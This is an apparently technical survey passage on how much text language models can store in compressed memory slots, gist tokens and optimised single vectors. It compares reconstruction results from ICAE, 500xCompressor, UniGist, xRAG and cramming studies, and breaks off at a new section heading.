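A language model can predict many words of an English text on its own, so Ge and colleagues also tested text it could not predict. They compressed three kinds of 512-token text into 128 slots. For "patterned random" text, they replaced each token of a normal text with the next one in the vocabulary list. The losses below are in bits, assuming the original figures use natural logarithms, as is usual.

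| Content | Loss (bits per token) | BLEU (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 0.01 | 99.3 |
| Patterned random text | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Completely random text | 6.6 | 0.2 |

Without any context, identifying one of Llama's 32,000 tokens takes 15 bits. When Llama has the preceding words of an ordinary text, its perplexity in these tests is about 9, so identifying the next token takes only 3.2 bits. By this estimate, the reader's knowledge of language supplies nearly 12 of the 15 bits, and the slots must supply the other 3.2, or about 1,600 bits for the whole text.

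The reader's knowledge doesn't help with random text. If the tokens were drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, a remaining loss of 6.6 bits means the slots supplied about 8.4 bits per token, or 4,300 bits in total. By this estimate, the slots carried more information about the random text than about the normal text, although the reader could restore almost none of the random text. BLEU therefore doesn't measure how much information the slots hold, whether the score is near zero or 99.

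Anyone who knew the rule could shift the patterned text's tokens back to recover the normal text, so both contain the same amount of information. The slots had room for that information, so capacity can't explain the failure. ICAE had learned to compress and restore familiar language, and shifting the tokens made the language unfamiliar. The test doesn't show whether the compressor failed to store the text or the reader failed to recover it. Crammed vectors can reproduce random text, so the limit doesn't apply to input vectors in general.

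The random text matters for checking a memory because ordinary documents contain small pieces of it, such as serial numbers, passwords and unfamiliar names, which can't be guessed from context. A compressor's high BLEU score on articles is therefore weak evidence that it would preserve an access code in one of them.

### 500xCompressor and texts newer than the reader

The model that reads the slots might also have memorized a particular text. In *500xCompressor*, Li and colleagues point out that texts from the Pile, the public collection used to train ICAE, may also have been in Llama's training data. They therefore tested on abstracts of papers published from January to April 2024, using a Llama 3 model whose training data ends in March 2023. They say this confirms that the restored content is in the compressed tokens. The test rules out recall of the abstracts themselves, but the model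 can still supply standard phrases and grammar.

Li and colleagues compressed abstracts of 96 to 480 tokens into 1, 4 or 16 memory slots. At every compression ratio, 500xCompressor restored the text better than ICAE did, by 12 to 19 points on ROUGE-L and 12 to 27 on BLEU. They compared the systems at equal numbers of slots, but each 500xCompressor slot holds 16 times as many numbers as an ICAE slot. For both systems, quality fell more steeply from 4 slots to 1 than from 16 to 4.

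Li and colleagues print an example in which 96 tokens of a pure mathematics abstract are compressed into 4. 500xCompressor's copy is fluent and close to the original, and they describe it as having "no information loss and hallucination", apart from a few mistakes and a little paraphrasing. One mistake changes "Kato complexes" to "Kato modules", and another changes a "sheaf" to a "cycle module". The words "module", "complex" and "sheaf" all occur in the source, but the copy attaches them to the wrong objects and so states a different theorem. ICAE's copy is clumsier overall but has "complexes" and "sheaves" in the right places in that sentence. 500xCompressor's reader also gave "complexes" when asked a question about theText, so an error in a copy doesn't always carry over to an answer.

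### What later compressors reach

These early results date from 2023 and 2024, and later compressors have reached ratios well above 4. Liu and Qiu (2025), in *Context Cascade Compression*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter compressor with a 3-billion-parameter reader on a million pages of documents. *Cosmos* (2025) used a small compressor of 12 transformer blocks on Wikipedia text, and *CCF* (2025) tested its compressor on three datasets, including one of computer code. *When Less is More* (2026) trained compressors of 0.6 to 90 billion parameters on web text, all for the same 8-billion-parameter Llama reader.

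| Compressor | Compression ratio | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Qiu | about 20 | Precision | 98.4% |
| Liu and Qiu | about 40 | Precision | 93.3% |
| *Cosmos* | 32 | Token accuracy | 100% |
| *CCF* | 32 | ROUGE-L | 0.88 on code, above 0.70 on the other two |
| *When Less is More* | 4 | BLEU | 0.90 to 0.97 |
| *When Less is More* | 16 | BLEU | 0.81 to 0.86 |
| *When Less is More* | 64 | BLEU | 0.17 to 0.33 |

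The rows can't be ranked against each other, because the texts, measures and vector sizes all differ. Liu and Qiu also trained the reader, which ICAE left unchanged. Their errors were concentrated towards the end of the text, as ICAE's were. They compared their system with DeepSeek-OCR, which compresses a text by processing it as an image and reached 59.1% at a ratio of about 20. So near-perfect copying at ratios of 20 to 30 is now possible on ordinary documents, but none of these figures comes from tests on random text.

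A reconstruction can also score highly while changing facts. In *When Less is More*, the Qwen compressors had BERTScores between 0.995 and 0.998 at a ratio of 4, so the measure barely distinguished between them. In one reconstruction from a larger compressor's slots, a "blue-banded bee" became a "honey bee", the more familiar insect. In another, the flower shook pollen onto the bee, whereas in the source the bee shook pollen out of the flower. When the researchers compressed passages with deliberately altered facts, such as Einstein being born in France, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen compressor preserved the altered fact in 84% of cases and the 32-billion one in 74%, although the larger one had the higher BLEU score. Ge and colleagues had expected more powerful models to allow higher compression without much forgetting. That may be true for exact wording, but a model that knows more also has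 more knowledge it can substitute for an unusual fact.

### Where gist tokens lose details

Unlike ICAE's memory slots, gist tokens are trained without a reconstruction objective. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?*, studied a version for long documents that is trained to predict the next token. The model processes a text in segments of 2,048 tokens and inserts a gist token after every 4, 8, 16 or 32 ordinary tokens. When it moves to the next segment, it keeps only the gist tokens' keys and values.

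To find out what each gist token retained, the researchers trained two separate decoders to recover the short stretch of text before it. One was a full 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the other a single transformer layer. The last column is the Llama decoder's accuracy multiplied by the number of tokens in the stretch.

| Compression ratio | One-layer decoder (%) | Full decoder (%) | Tokens recovered per gist token |
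|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53.9 | 77.3 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 19.2 | 39.9 | 3.2 |
| 16 | 9.6 | 19.3 | 3.1 |
| 32 | 5.1 | 10.0 | 3.2 |

The full decoder recovered about three tokens per gist token at every ratio. At ratios of 16 and 32, some of these are probably common words that any decoder would guess. The figures are lower limits on what the gist tokens held, since each decoder was trained for only 2,000 steps and the larger one recovered much more from the same vectors. Even so, recovering only three of every four tokens from the keys and values of every layer is a poor result, and Deng and colleagues call it a severe bottleneck.

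Deng and colleagues then identified three situations in which the model failed. One is just after a segment boundary, where it has almost nothing but gist tokens to work from. Further into a segment, it also has the full recent text. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they cut the context so that the answer began either in the middle of a segment or at a boundary. Accuracy was about 50% in the middle and 32% at the boundary.

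Surprising details are also more likely to disappear. The researchers inserted a sentence into each document saying that the "special food" of the document's subject was a certain word. In a second version, the sentence named the special food of an unrelated "Mr. Tree" instead. The table shows the share of inserted food words that the model could later retrieve.

| Compression ratio | About the document's subject (%) | About "Mr. Tree" (%) |
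|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89.8 | 89.6 |
| 8 | 50.7 | 35.8 |
| 16 | 26.0 | 18.0 |
| 32 | 19.6 | 16.8 |

At a compression ratio of 4 the unrelated subject made no difference, but at 8 it lowered the score by 15 points. Tests with planted numbers gave the same pattern. This fits the estimate from ICAE's random text that unpredictable content needs more bits from the slots. Such content should therefore degrade first when space runs short. However, these scores measure retrieval, and a planted sentence may also be easier to find when its subject appears throughout the document, even if both versions were stored equally well.

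The compressed model often finds a long exact string and starts it correctly, but then makes an error. Asked to recall a 32-digit identifier, it got the first 8 digits right in 77.3% of cases, the first 16 in 52.5% and all 32 in 38.2%. Three models that could read the full text each scored the same at all three lengths, with scores between 82.6% and 100%, because once they had found the identifier they copied it without error. A constant 3% chance of error at each digit would give 78%, 61% and 38%, which is close to the compressed model's results for 8 and 32 digits but higher than its result for 16. A tester who checks only the first few characters of a code would therefore overestimate how much of it survives.

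Adding a reconstruction loss improved recall mainly at low compression ratios. Deng and colleagues retrained the model with a one-layer decoder that had to rebuild each stretch of text from its gist token. At a ratio of 4, the score on recall tasks with planted details rose from 40.6 to 62.0, compared with 93.9 for the model with the full text. At a ratio of 16, it rose only from 13.8 to 14.7. Scores for answering questions from retrieved documents barely changed at either ratio, presumably because those questions depend more on the general content.

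### A shortcut during training

In *UniGist*, the same group (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later proposed that gist tokens retain so little because the model is trained in segments. Most tokens have plenty of uncompressed text just before them in the same segment, and that text is usually enough to predict the next token. The model can therefore reach a low loss while mostly ignoring the gist tokens from earlier segments, so training does little to make it store details in them.

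Two observations support this. In a trained model, most tokens attended little to anything before their own segment, even on a task that required finding a planted item further back. Near the end of a segment, the model's loss was also about the same as that of a model with full access to the earlier text, so those tokens provided almost no training signal for compression.

UniGist trains without dividing the text into segments. Each token can attend directly to a short window of recent text and to 128 special tokens at the start, but to the rest of the earlier text only through gist tokens. At a compression ratio of 4 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama, UniGist scored 91.3 on recall tasks, compared with 61.8 for Activation Beacon, a leading method that trains in segments, and 99.3 for the model with the full text. UniGist also numbers positions differently and adds the special tokens, so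 the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the segments. But the size of the gain suggests that earlier methods lost much of their accuracy because of how they were trained, not because of a limit on what gist tokens can hold. UniGist achieved this gain without a reconstruction loss, by making gist tokens necessary for prediction more often.

### Restating xRAG vectors

xRAG compresses much more heavily, turning a whole passage into a single vector by way of an embedding made for search. Łajewska, Hardalov and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs*, gave such vectors to a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and asked it to restate the content, using the same kinds of request as in xRAG's own training. They used 450 texts of one, five or ten sentences from three question-answering datasets.

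The average BERTScore F1 was 0.66, and the restatements kept 28% of the entities. They usually had the right general topic but lost numbers, dates and names. Texts from xRAG's own training set did no better, at 0.65 and 25%, so the system had not simply memorised its training passages. Five-sentence texts scored higher than single-sentence texts, at 0.72 against 0.57. One would expect the opposite if capacity were the only limit. Łajewska and colleagues attribute this to xRAG's training data, which consists mostly of longer passages.

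They then kept xRAG's frozen search model but trained the projector differently, first to restore single sentences and then to restore longer texts with one vector for each sentence. With one vector per sentence, the share of entities kept rose from 13% to 50%, and the share of plain numbers rose from 9% to 50%. Because the search model had not changed, its embeddings must already have contained many of the missing details, and the original projector had failed to pass them on in a form that the reader could use. A failed reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a detail is absent from a vector, at least until someone has tried a better-trained decoder.

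### Slots trained for reconstruction and slots trained otherwise

These systems differ in too many ways to show how much the training objective matters. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, made a more controlled comparison. He trained encoders of the same design on different objectives, froze them, and kept only the final hidden state at the last token of each 512-token text. A new decoder then learned to rebuild all the tokens from that one vector. The decoder never saw the correct preceding tokens, which makes this test harder than teacher forcing. He used two architectures, an ordinary transformer and a "masked mixer", which combines positions with fixed learned weights instead of attention.

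| Encoder's training | Tokens recovered, mixer (%) | Tokens recovered, transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Next-token prediction | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Next-token prediction, then search | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Reconstruction | 77.0 | 33.5 |
| Reconstruction, then search | 5.5 | not tested |

Training an encoder to predict the next token made its vectors hardly more informative than those of an untrained control with random weights. Badger also reports a ratio meant to express how much of the input's information a vector contains. The mixer scores 0.36 after next-token training, but the untrained encoder scores 0.34. Nearly all of the 0.36 must therefore reflect what a decoder learns about common words, so it doesn't mean that the vector contains a third of the text.

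Training for search after training for reconstruction reduced recovery to 5.5%. A search embedding has to place a passage near the questions it answers, which evidently doesn't require preserving the wording. xRAG starts from search embeddings, which helps explain why its vectors preserve the topic better than the details.

Larger pretrained models did no better on long texts. From the vectors of BERT, a Llama model and a Qwen model, decoders recovered 5% to 6% of 512-token texts and 35% to 40% of 16-token texts. Badger suggests that this dependence on length is why earlier researchers could recover short prompts from a model's hidden states.

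Badger's explanation is that predicting one token seldom requires more than a few of the earlier ones, so the training objective doesn't reward collecting the entire text at the last position. The other positions may still hold it. Another objection to the method is that reconstruction training shapes vectors to suit a decoder, whereas other vectors might contain information in a form that a decoder can't learn to use within the computing budget (about 24 hours on one fast processor). Badger checked the method only on the reconstruction encoders. For the mixer, the new decoder recovered 77% of the tokens, compared with 92% for the decoder trained with the encoder. The method therefore does underestimate how much information the vectors contain, but the size of the error for other kinds of vectors is unknown.

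A model can learn to reconstruct text from memory vectors with little loss in prediction accuracy. Badger built a memory model in which an encoder turns each chunk of 256 tokens into one vector and a decoder uses the vectors in place of the chunks. He then tested whether the decoder could copy the earlier text when given the correct preceding tokens of the copy. A model trained only on prediction scored 43.7%, about the same as its ordinary next-token accuracy of 43.2%, so the vectors contributed almost nothing. Training on both objectives raised copying accuracy to 86.1% and lowered next-token accuracy only to 42.1%. Copying from the vectors alone was harder, and a model trained specifically to do it reached 50.6%.

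In another experiment, Badger attached a new decoder to a frozen reconstruction encoder, whose vectors held nearly the entire text. At first, the decoder learned to copy no better than it did without the vectors. He suspects that predicting from the preceding tokens was easier than learning to decode the vectors, much like the shortcut that UniGist was designed to remove. He then trained the decoder on the vectors alone before letting it see any preceding tokens, and after that it used the vectors to copy.

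## How much text one optimised vector can hold

When a reader model can't rebuild a text from memory slots, the compressor may have lost something, the reader may be unable to use what the slots contain, or the vectors may be too small. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov and colleagues examined the last possibility. They searched directly for each text's crammed vectors instead of using a compressor.

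### The theoretical bound

A vector of $d$ numbers, each stored in $b$ bits, can take at most $2^{db}$ different values. Greedy decoding always produces the same text from the same input, so each value leads to at most one text of $L$ tokens. A vocabulary $\mathcal V$ allows $|\mathcal V|^L$ texts of that length. If every one of them is to have its own vector, $2^{db}$ must be at least $|\mathcal V|^L$, which gives

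$$L\le\frac{d\times b}{\log_2|\mathcal V|}.$$

For Llama-3.2-1B, $d$ is 2,048, $b$ is 16 and the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so the bound is 32,768/16.97, or about 1,931 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B has vectors twice as long, which doubles the bound to about 3,862.

The bound applies to a scheme that has to work for every possible text, so particular texts can be much longer. For example, a vector that makes the model repeat one word forever would produce a text of unlimited length. How much text a vector can hold in practice therefore depends on how predictable the text is.

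### Decoding capacity, token gain and information gain

Kuratov and colleagues used 50 texts at each of 16 lengths, from 64 to 3,072 tokens. They optimised each vector for up to 5,000 steps, stopping early if the model's top prediction was correct for every token in the text. For the larger models and longer texts, optimisation took 10 to 20 minutes per text on a fast processor.

*Decoding capacity* is the length of the longest text for which the model predicts more than 99% of the tokens correctly under teacher forcing. *Token gain* is the number of tokens the model predicts correctly with the vector minus the number without it. *Information gain* is the reduction in the text's total cross-entropy, in bits, when the vector is added.

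Suppose a tester trains one vector for the first four tokens of a text, another for the first six and a third for the first eight. The model gets 4 of 4, 6 of 6 and 6 of 8 tokens right. The last result, 75%, is below the threshold, so the decoding capacity is 6 tokens. The table gives invented figures for the six-token text.

| Token | Bits without the vector | Ranked first? | Bits with the vector | Ranked first? |
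|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 12.0 | no | 0.1 | yes |
| hid | 9.0 | no | 0.1 | yes |
| the | 0.9 | yes | 0.1 | yes |
| spare | 8.0 | no | 0.1 | yes |
| key | 0.7 | yes | 0.1 | yes |
| outside | 6.0 | no | 0.1 | yes |
| Total | 36.6 | 2 | 0.6 | 6 |

The token gain is 6 − 2 = 4, and the information gain is 36.6 − 0.6 = 36 bits. Token gain counts "Dana" and "outside" equally, although the name was much harder to predict. Information gain counts "Dana" as 11.9 bits and "outside" as 5.9.

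The 99% threshold allows 15 wrong tokens in a text of 1,568, and a vector that reaches it can still fail completely under greedy decoding. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov et al., 2026) therefore required every token to be right. It extended the text one token at a time and stopped when the search could no longer find a vector that reproduced all of it. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 1,438 tokens on books, with a standard deviation of 380, so the stricter standard lowers the figure only a little.

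### Books, new fiction and random words

Kuratov and colleagues used three kinds of text: old books from Project Gutenberg, which the models had probably seen in training; fan fiction published after October 2024, which they could not have seen; and words drawn at random from a list of 100,000. The table shows six of the fourteen models, including Mamba, which isn't a transformer.

| Model | Capacity, books (tokens) | Capacity, random words (tokens) | Information gain, books (bits) | Information gain, random words (bits) |
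|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 | 396 | 501 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 139 | 793 | 1,108 |
| Mamba-1.4B | 512 | 288 | 1,600 | 2,062 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 460 | 3,292 | 3,383 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 4,541 |

Llama-3.1-8B also reached 1,568 tokens on fan fiction, with an information gain of 4,769 bits. Having seen the books in training evidently gave it little or no advantage.

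Random words halved the vector's capacity in tokens but lowered the information gain by only 7%. As Kuratov and colleagues acknowledge, random words make the task slightly too easy, because the tokenizer splits many of them into several tokens and the later tokens are easier to guess than the first.

### A limit in bits

To find out what sets the limit, Kuratov and colleagues compared each text's cross-entropy before and after training the vector. The results follow a simple rule. If $H$ is the cross-entropy without the vector and $C$ is a constant for the model, the cross-entropy that remains is roughly

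$$\max(0,\;H-C).$$

Llama-3.2-1B has a $C$ of about 2,100 bits. With one trained vector, it can reproduce a text whose total cross-entropy without the vector is 1,500 bits, whatever the text's length. If the total is 3,000 bits without the vector, about 900 bits remain after the vector is trained, so some tokens remain uncertain.

A crammed vector, like ICAE's slots, only has to supply what the reader model can't predict. If ordinary text takes 3.2 bits per token, as it did for ICAE's reader, 4,866 bits would cover about 1,520 tokens, close to the 1,568 that Kuratov and colleagues measured. Random words take more bits per token, so the same number of bits covers fewer of them.

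How much of a vector's capacity a text uses depends on the model that reads the vector. A page of Latin liturgy might use less capacity with a model that has seen it many times than with one that has not.

A single constant in bits is a good approximation for the newer transformers that Kuratov and colleagues tested, and a rough one for the other models. For the Llama models and OLMo-1B, the information gain on random words was within 7% of that on books. For Pythia, OPT and Mamba, the full results show a gain 26% to 50% higher on random words, though Kuratov and colleagues mention only Pythia as an exception.

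### How much of the space the vectors use

Kuratov and colleagues divided the token gain by the theoretical bound to measure how much of its capacity each model uses. Llama-3.1-8B, with a bound of 3,862 tokens, gained 1,094 tokens (28%) on books and 623 (16%) on random words. Among models with about a billion parameters and vectors of 2,048 numbers, OPT and Pythia use 6% to 8% of capacity on books, while Llama, OLMo and Mamba use 17% to 22%. The vectors are the same size, so the difference must come from the models, and Kuratov and colleagues suspect that it reflects the quality of their training.

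These shares overstate how much of a vector's capacity is used, because the bound counts each token as 17 bits, while the model needs only about 3 bits to encode a token of an English book. Measured in bits, the vector for Llama-3.1-8B supplied 4,866 of a possible 65,536, or 7%.

Kuratov and colleagues' second conclusion, that Llama-3.1-8B makes better use of the same space than Llama-3.2-3B, probably rests on a wrong vector length. They list both models' vectors at 4,096 numbers, but *Memory Tokens* (Sastre and Rosá, 2025) lists the smaller model's at 3,072. With that figure, the models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters use 15%, 16% and 16% of the space for random words. For books, the share still rises with model size, from 22% to 25% to 28%, and the larger models' better predictions help there.

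At 16 bits per number, the vector for Llama-3.1-8B takes up 8,192 bytes, which is more than the text it replaces. By contrast, zlib, an ordinary compression program, shrinks the same books by a factor of 2.3.

Capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. With 32 vectors, Pythia-160M reproduced 2,016 tokens, which together with the vectors fill its input limit of 2,048 positions. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 512 tokens from one vector and 7,168 from 16, or 448 per vector. Kuratov and colleagues estimate that all 120,000 tokens of *The Hobbit* would fit into 128 vectors for Llama-3.1-8B or 256 for Llama-3.2-1B. They did not test this, and Llama-3.2-1B was already holding fewer tokens per vector at 16 vectors than at one.

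### When the search fails

Sastre and Rosá ran a smaller study of the same technique, using 20 excerpts from a recent English blog post and 20 from a Spanish university website. The table shows how many the models rebuilt perfectly.

| Model | Blog, about 23 tokens | Blog, about 213 tokens | Spanish website, about 237 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | 1 | 3 |
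| Llama-3.2-3B | 17 | 7 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The results for Llama-3.2-1B are surprising, since Kuratov and colleagues got 512 tokens of a book into one vector for the same model. Requiring perfect copies explains only some of the difference, because the average teacher-forced accuracy on the longer blog excerpts was just 60%. The excerpts probably weren't too unpredictable to fit either, since even at 7 bits per token, 213 tokens would take about 1,500 bits, and the model's limit is around 2,100. The search is a better explanation, because Sastre and Rosá allowed 3,000 steps instead of 5,000 and made each step at least 20 times as large.

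Tarasov and colleagues found more direct evidence that the search matters. They restricted each vector to a smaller set of directions, which were optimised along with the vector. This can only remove possible solutions, yet the average for SmolLM2-1.7B rose from 335 tokens to 957, and that for Llama-3.1-8B from 1,438 to 1,697. The first search had therefore missed better vectors that were available to it. A measured capacity is a lower limit, and a failed search doesn't prove that no vector can hold the text.

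Capacity also depends on the depth of the model that reads the vector. Tarasov and colleagues cut Llama-3.1-8B down to its first few layers and retrained it briefly to repair the damage. From vectors of the same length, it could reproduce 97 tokens with one layer, 184 with two and 400 with four. They suggest that the layers "unpack" the content step by step. SmolLM2-1.7B reproduced more tokens with its first 8 layers (455) than with all 24 (335), which contradicts their conclusion that capacity always rises with depth. That drop probably reflects the search as well, since the restricted search reached 957 tokens with the full model.

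### Many vectors for one text

Two vectors optimised to hold the same text can point in very different directions. Kuratov and colleagues took 64-token passages from government reports and trained several vectors for each from different random starting points. Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B reproduced the passage perfectly from every vector. But vectors for the same passage almost never had a cosine similarity above 0.8, and their similarities overlapped considerably with those between vectors for different passages. Tarasov and colleagues found that even vectors trained from the same starting point ended up nearly at right angles when the step size differed.

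Points between two vectors that encode the same text don't reliably reproduce it either. Kuratov and colleagues moved in a straight line from one such vector to another and found errors along the way in every case they examined.

This scatter helps explain why so much of the theoretical capacity goes unused, because the bound assumes that every vector is available for a different text. It also means that an auditor who suspects a vector contains a certain document can't check by optimising a new vector to hold that document and comparing the two. A low similarity would not show that the document is absent, so the auditor would have to run the model with the suspect vector and read the output.

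### Hundreds of tokens in one pass

In the experiments so far, the model writes the text one token at a time, and each correct token helps it predict the next. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, removed this help. They trained two vectors, $e$ and $m$, and gave a frozen model the input

$$[e,\;m,\;m,\;\dots,\;m],$$

with as many positions as the text has tokens. The model then predicts the whole text at once, one token at each position. It never receives any of the text's actual tokens, so it can only tell the copies of $m$ apart by their positions.

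Llama-3.1-8B produced up to 724 tokens of natural text this way, again with at least 99% of them right, and 512 tokens of random words. Llama-3.2-1B reached 362 and 256 tokens respectively. Two vectors were needed. When Mezentsev and Oseledets repeated a single vector at every position, Llama-3.2-1B got only 45% of the tokens right in texts of two tokens. With $e$ in front, it got almost all of them right in texts of 256 tokens. They suggest that one vector may hold the content while the other plays a structural role, perhaps by giving the model a fixed point for its attention.

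If so, different texts should be able to share one of the vectors, and they can share either one with similar results. When 256 texts shared either $e$ or $m$, the best of ten attempts reproduced 99% or more of each text on average, though a typical attempt reproduced only 83% to 86%. So either vector can carry the information that distinguishes one text from another.

Natural text has a smaller advantage over random words in a single pass than in ordinary cramming. Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce about twice as many tokens of books as of random words when it wrote them one by one, but only 1.4 times as many in a single pass. The capacity in bits is also no longer constant across kinds of text. With Llama-3.2-3B, the longest random texts it could reproduce contained about 1.6 times as much information, measured by the model's own probabilities, as the longest book passages. Without the preceding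 words, a model can't make full use of its ability to predict the next one, so the vectors must supply more of the predictable part too.

The vectors also reflect more than the words of the text. Mezentsev and Oseledets had a model write ten continuations of each of 50 book passages, then trained vectors for the continuations. Vectors for continuations of the same passage were closer to each other than vectors for continuations of different passages, even among pairs of texts that were equally similar in wording or meaning. The vectors were never trained on the passages themselves, so this similarity must have come from traces of each passage in its continuations. The effect is small and the setting artificial, but it means that a vector can carry hints about a source that aren't obvious from the reconstructed text.

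In a follow-up with Llama-3.2-1B, *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens*, Bondarenko, Palkin and Tikunov (2026) trained separate pairs of vectors for texts, versions with typing errors, and paraphrases. In two-dimensional plots, the $m$ vectors of related versions clustered together more clearly than the $e$ vectors, though this evidence is weak because the plots were judged by eye. When the researchers pushed $e$ towards a sentence embedding of the text, reconstruction suffered, and with a gentler push the two stayed almost unrelated. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't require a vector to resemble other representations of the text's meaning. Requiring only that texts with similar sentence embeddings also get similar $e$ vectors worked better.

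The solutions for one-pass generation are less scattered than crammed vectors. The model still fails to reproduce the text at points along a straight line between two solutions, but Mezentsev and Oseledets could always find a slightly curved path, at most 1.2 times as long as the line, along which it kept reproducing the text. They take this as a sign that a network could learn to produce such vectors.

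### What this implies for compressors and soft prompts

Given these figures, it is unsafe to assume that a vector is too small to contain a given piece of information. A random key of 32 hexadecimal digits carries 128 bits, less than 3% of what one crammed vector supplied to Llama-3.1-8B. A memory slot of that vector's size could hold a password and much more, and a soft prompt could hold passages from its training data. Only the theoretical bound can show that something is too large to fit, and it is too high to rule out much.

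Optimising a vector for one text has advantages that a trained compressor lacks, so the results don't show what a compressor actually stores. The search works on one text at a time, checks the model's output against that text at every step, and can end at any vector that works. A compressor has to compute its vectors in a single pass, using weights shared across all texts. The vectors that work for a given text are scattered, which makes this harder to learn because there is no single correct vector to train the compressor to produce.

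In practice, an optimised vector can hold far more than a slot written by a trained compressor. ICAE's 128 slots carried about 4,300 bits in total, or 34 bits each, by the earlier estimate from its loss on random text. One crammed vector carried more than 4,500 bits on random words. Sastre and Rosá make a similar comparison with 500xCompressor, which scored about 0.6 on ROUGE-L when it compressed texts of roughly 200 tokens into a single slot. Llama-3.1-8B rebuilt texts of that length perfectly from their vectors, each with a sixteenth as many numbers as that slot, so lack of space can't account for the compressor's errors.

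A compressor trained only for answers or continuations is also not rewarded for keeping the exact wording, even if it has extra capacity, whereas cramming rewards only exact wording.

A vector that holds a text does not necessarily let the model work with that text. Sastre and Rosá tried without success to use their vectors for tasks other than reconstruction, although the same vectors made the model recite every word. They believe that a model should be able to answer questions from such a vector, but that it may need fine-tuning first.

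## Attention and intervention studies of how the model uses the vectors

Some researchers look at a model's attention to learn what the model does with a vector besides reciting a text from it. Others intervene, blocking or changing part of the computation and measuring how the output changes.

### Slots that specialise in one stretch of text

In most compressors, every memory slot can draw on the whole source text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Chunking for Soft Prompts*, tested whether different slots nevertheless specialize in different parts of it. For a compressor called PCC, they plotted how strongly each slot's position attended to each source token. After 1,000 training steps, the attention had no visible structure. After 90,000 steps, each slot attended mainly to one continuous stretch of text. The cosine similarities between the finished slots and the source tokens'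 embeddings showed the same pattern.

ICAE didn't develop this pattern, as its 128 slots for a 512-token text showed no clear division. PCC's blocks became more distinct as the number of texts in a dataset grew, so they may be an average pattern that many single texts don't follow. The 2025 paper on a compressor called PISCO claimed that slots don't specialise when the reader model is frozen, which Liu and colleagues dispute. PCC and ICAE both have frozen readers, but only PCC's slots specialise, so freezing the reader can't be the deciding factor.

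Liu and colleagues then forced the slots to specialise. They cut the text into as many equal blocks as there are slots and used a mask that lets slot *t* attend only to block *t* and the earlier slots. At a compression ratio of 16, with the same compressor model, this raised the average F1 on four question-answering datasets from 48.8 to 52.0. F1 here measures word overlap between the reader's answer and the correct one.

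Dividing the text therefore helps, but the mask doesn't confine a slot's content to its own block. The source tokens can still attend to all earlier text, so the hidden states in block 5 may contain information from block 1, which slot 5 can then encode. To find out what one slot holds, a tester could replace it with a slot from another document and see which parts of the reconstruction change.

### Why attention weights don't show use

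These plots show attention inside the compressor, so they indicate where a slot got its information, not how the reader uses it. Attention inside the reader is more relevant, but a high weight on a vector doesn't prove that the reader uses it.

One reason is that a position's contribution depends on the length of its value vector as well as its attention weight. Suppose one position has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 5. Their contributions have lengths of 0.09 and 0.5, so the position with less attention contributes over five times as much.

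Language models also tend to attend heavily to the first position whatever it contains, which researchers call an *attention sink*. Tarasov and colleagues measured this as the average weight that the later positions give to position 0. For a layer $\ell$ with attention matrix $A_\ell$ and an input of $s$ positions, it is

$$m_\ell=\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{q=1}^{s-1}A_\ell(q,0).$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, the first position of an ordinary text received 71% of the attention on average, although it holds only a start-of-text marker. A crammed vector in the same position received 38%. A large share of attention therefore doesn't by itself show that a position holds information about the text.

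Even a large contribution at one layer may have no effect on the output if later layers don't use it, so Tarasov and colleagues then blocked the attention to see what changed.

### Near-perfect accuracy and almost no correct text

They first needed vectors that really do reproduce their texts, which the original cramming study's 99% threshold doesn't guarantee. Tarasov and colleagues repeated that study's kind of training on books and then let the models write the texts by greedy decoding. They report several sets of runs, which differ widely:

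| Model and text length | Accuracy, teacher forcing (%) | Accuracy, greedy decoding (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, 512 tokens | 99.0 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 1,024 tokens | 99.0 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 1,568 tokens | 99.1 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 1,568 tokens, second set | 99.7 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 1,568 tokens, third set | 99.96 | 40.4 |

The 99.1% accuracy in the third row means about 15 wrong tokens per text, always including the first two. Teacher forcing hides the effect of these early errors because it supplies the correct opening tokens, whereas greedy decoding continues from the model's own wrong ones.

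The errors may cluster at the start because the model has to predict the first token from the vector alone, while for later tokens it also has the preceding text. Tarasov and colleagues tripled the weight of the first two tokens in the training loss. This corrected the first token in most texts but rarely the second, and greedy accuracy stayed below 2%.

The last row is consistent with the others, despite how it looks. An accuracy of 99.96% means an average of 0.6 wrong tokens per text, so many texts must have had none. The greedy scores had a standard deviation of 48.6, close to the maximum of 49.1 for scores between 0 and 100 with this average. Nearly all the scores must therefore have been close to 0 or 100, with the model copying roughly 40% of the texts in full and getting almost nothing right in the rest. If each failed text had one wrong token under teacher forcing, the average accuracy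 would be 99.96%, as reported. The 40.4% is thus mostly the share of texts with no errors, and the other rows had almost no such texts.

### Cramming one token at a time

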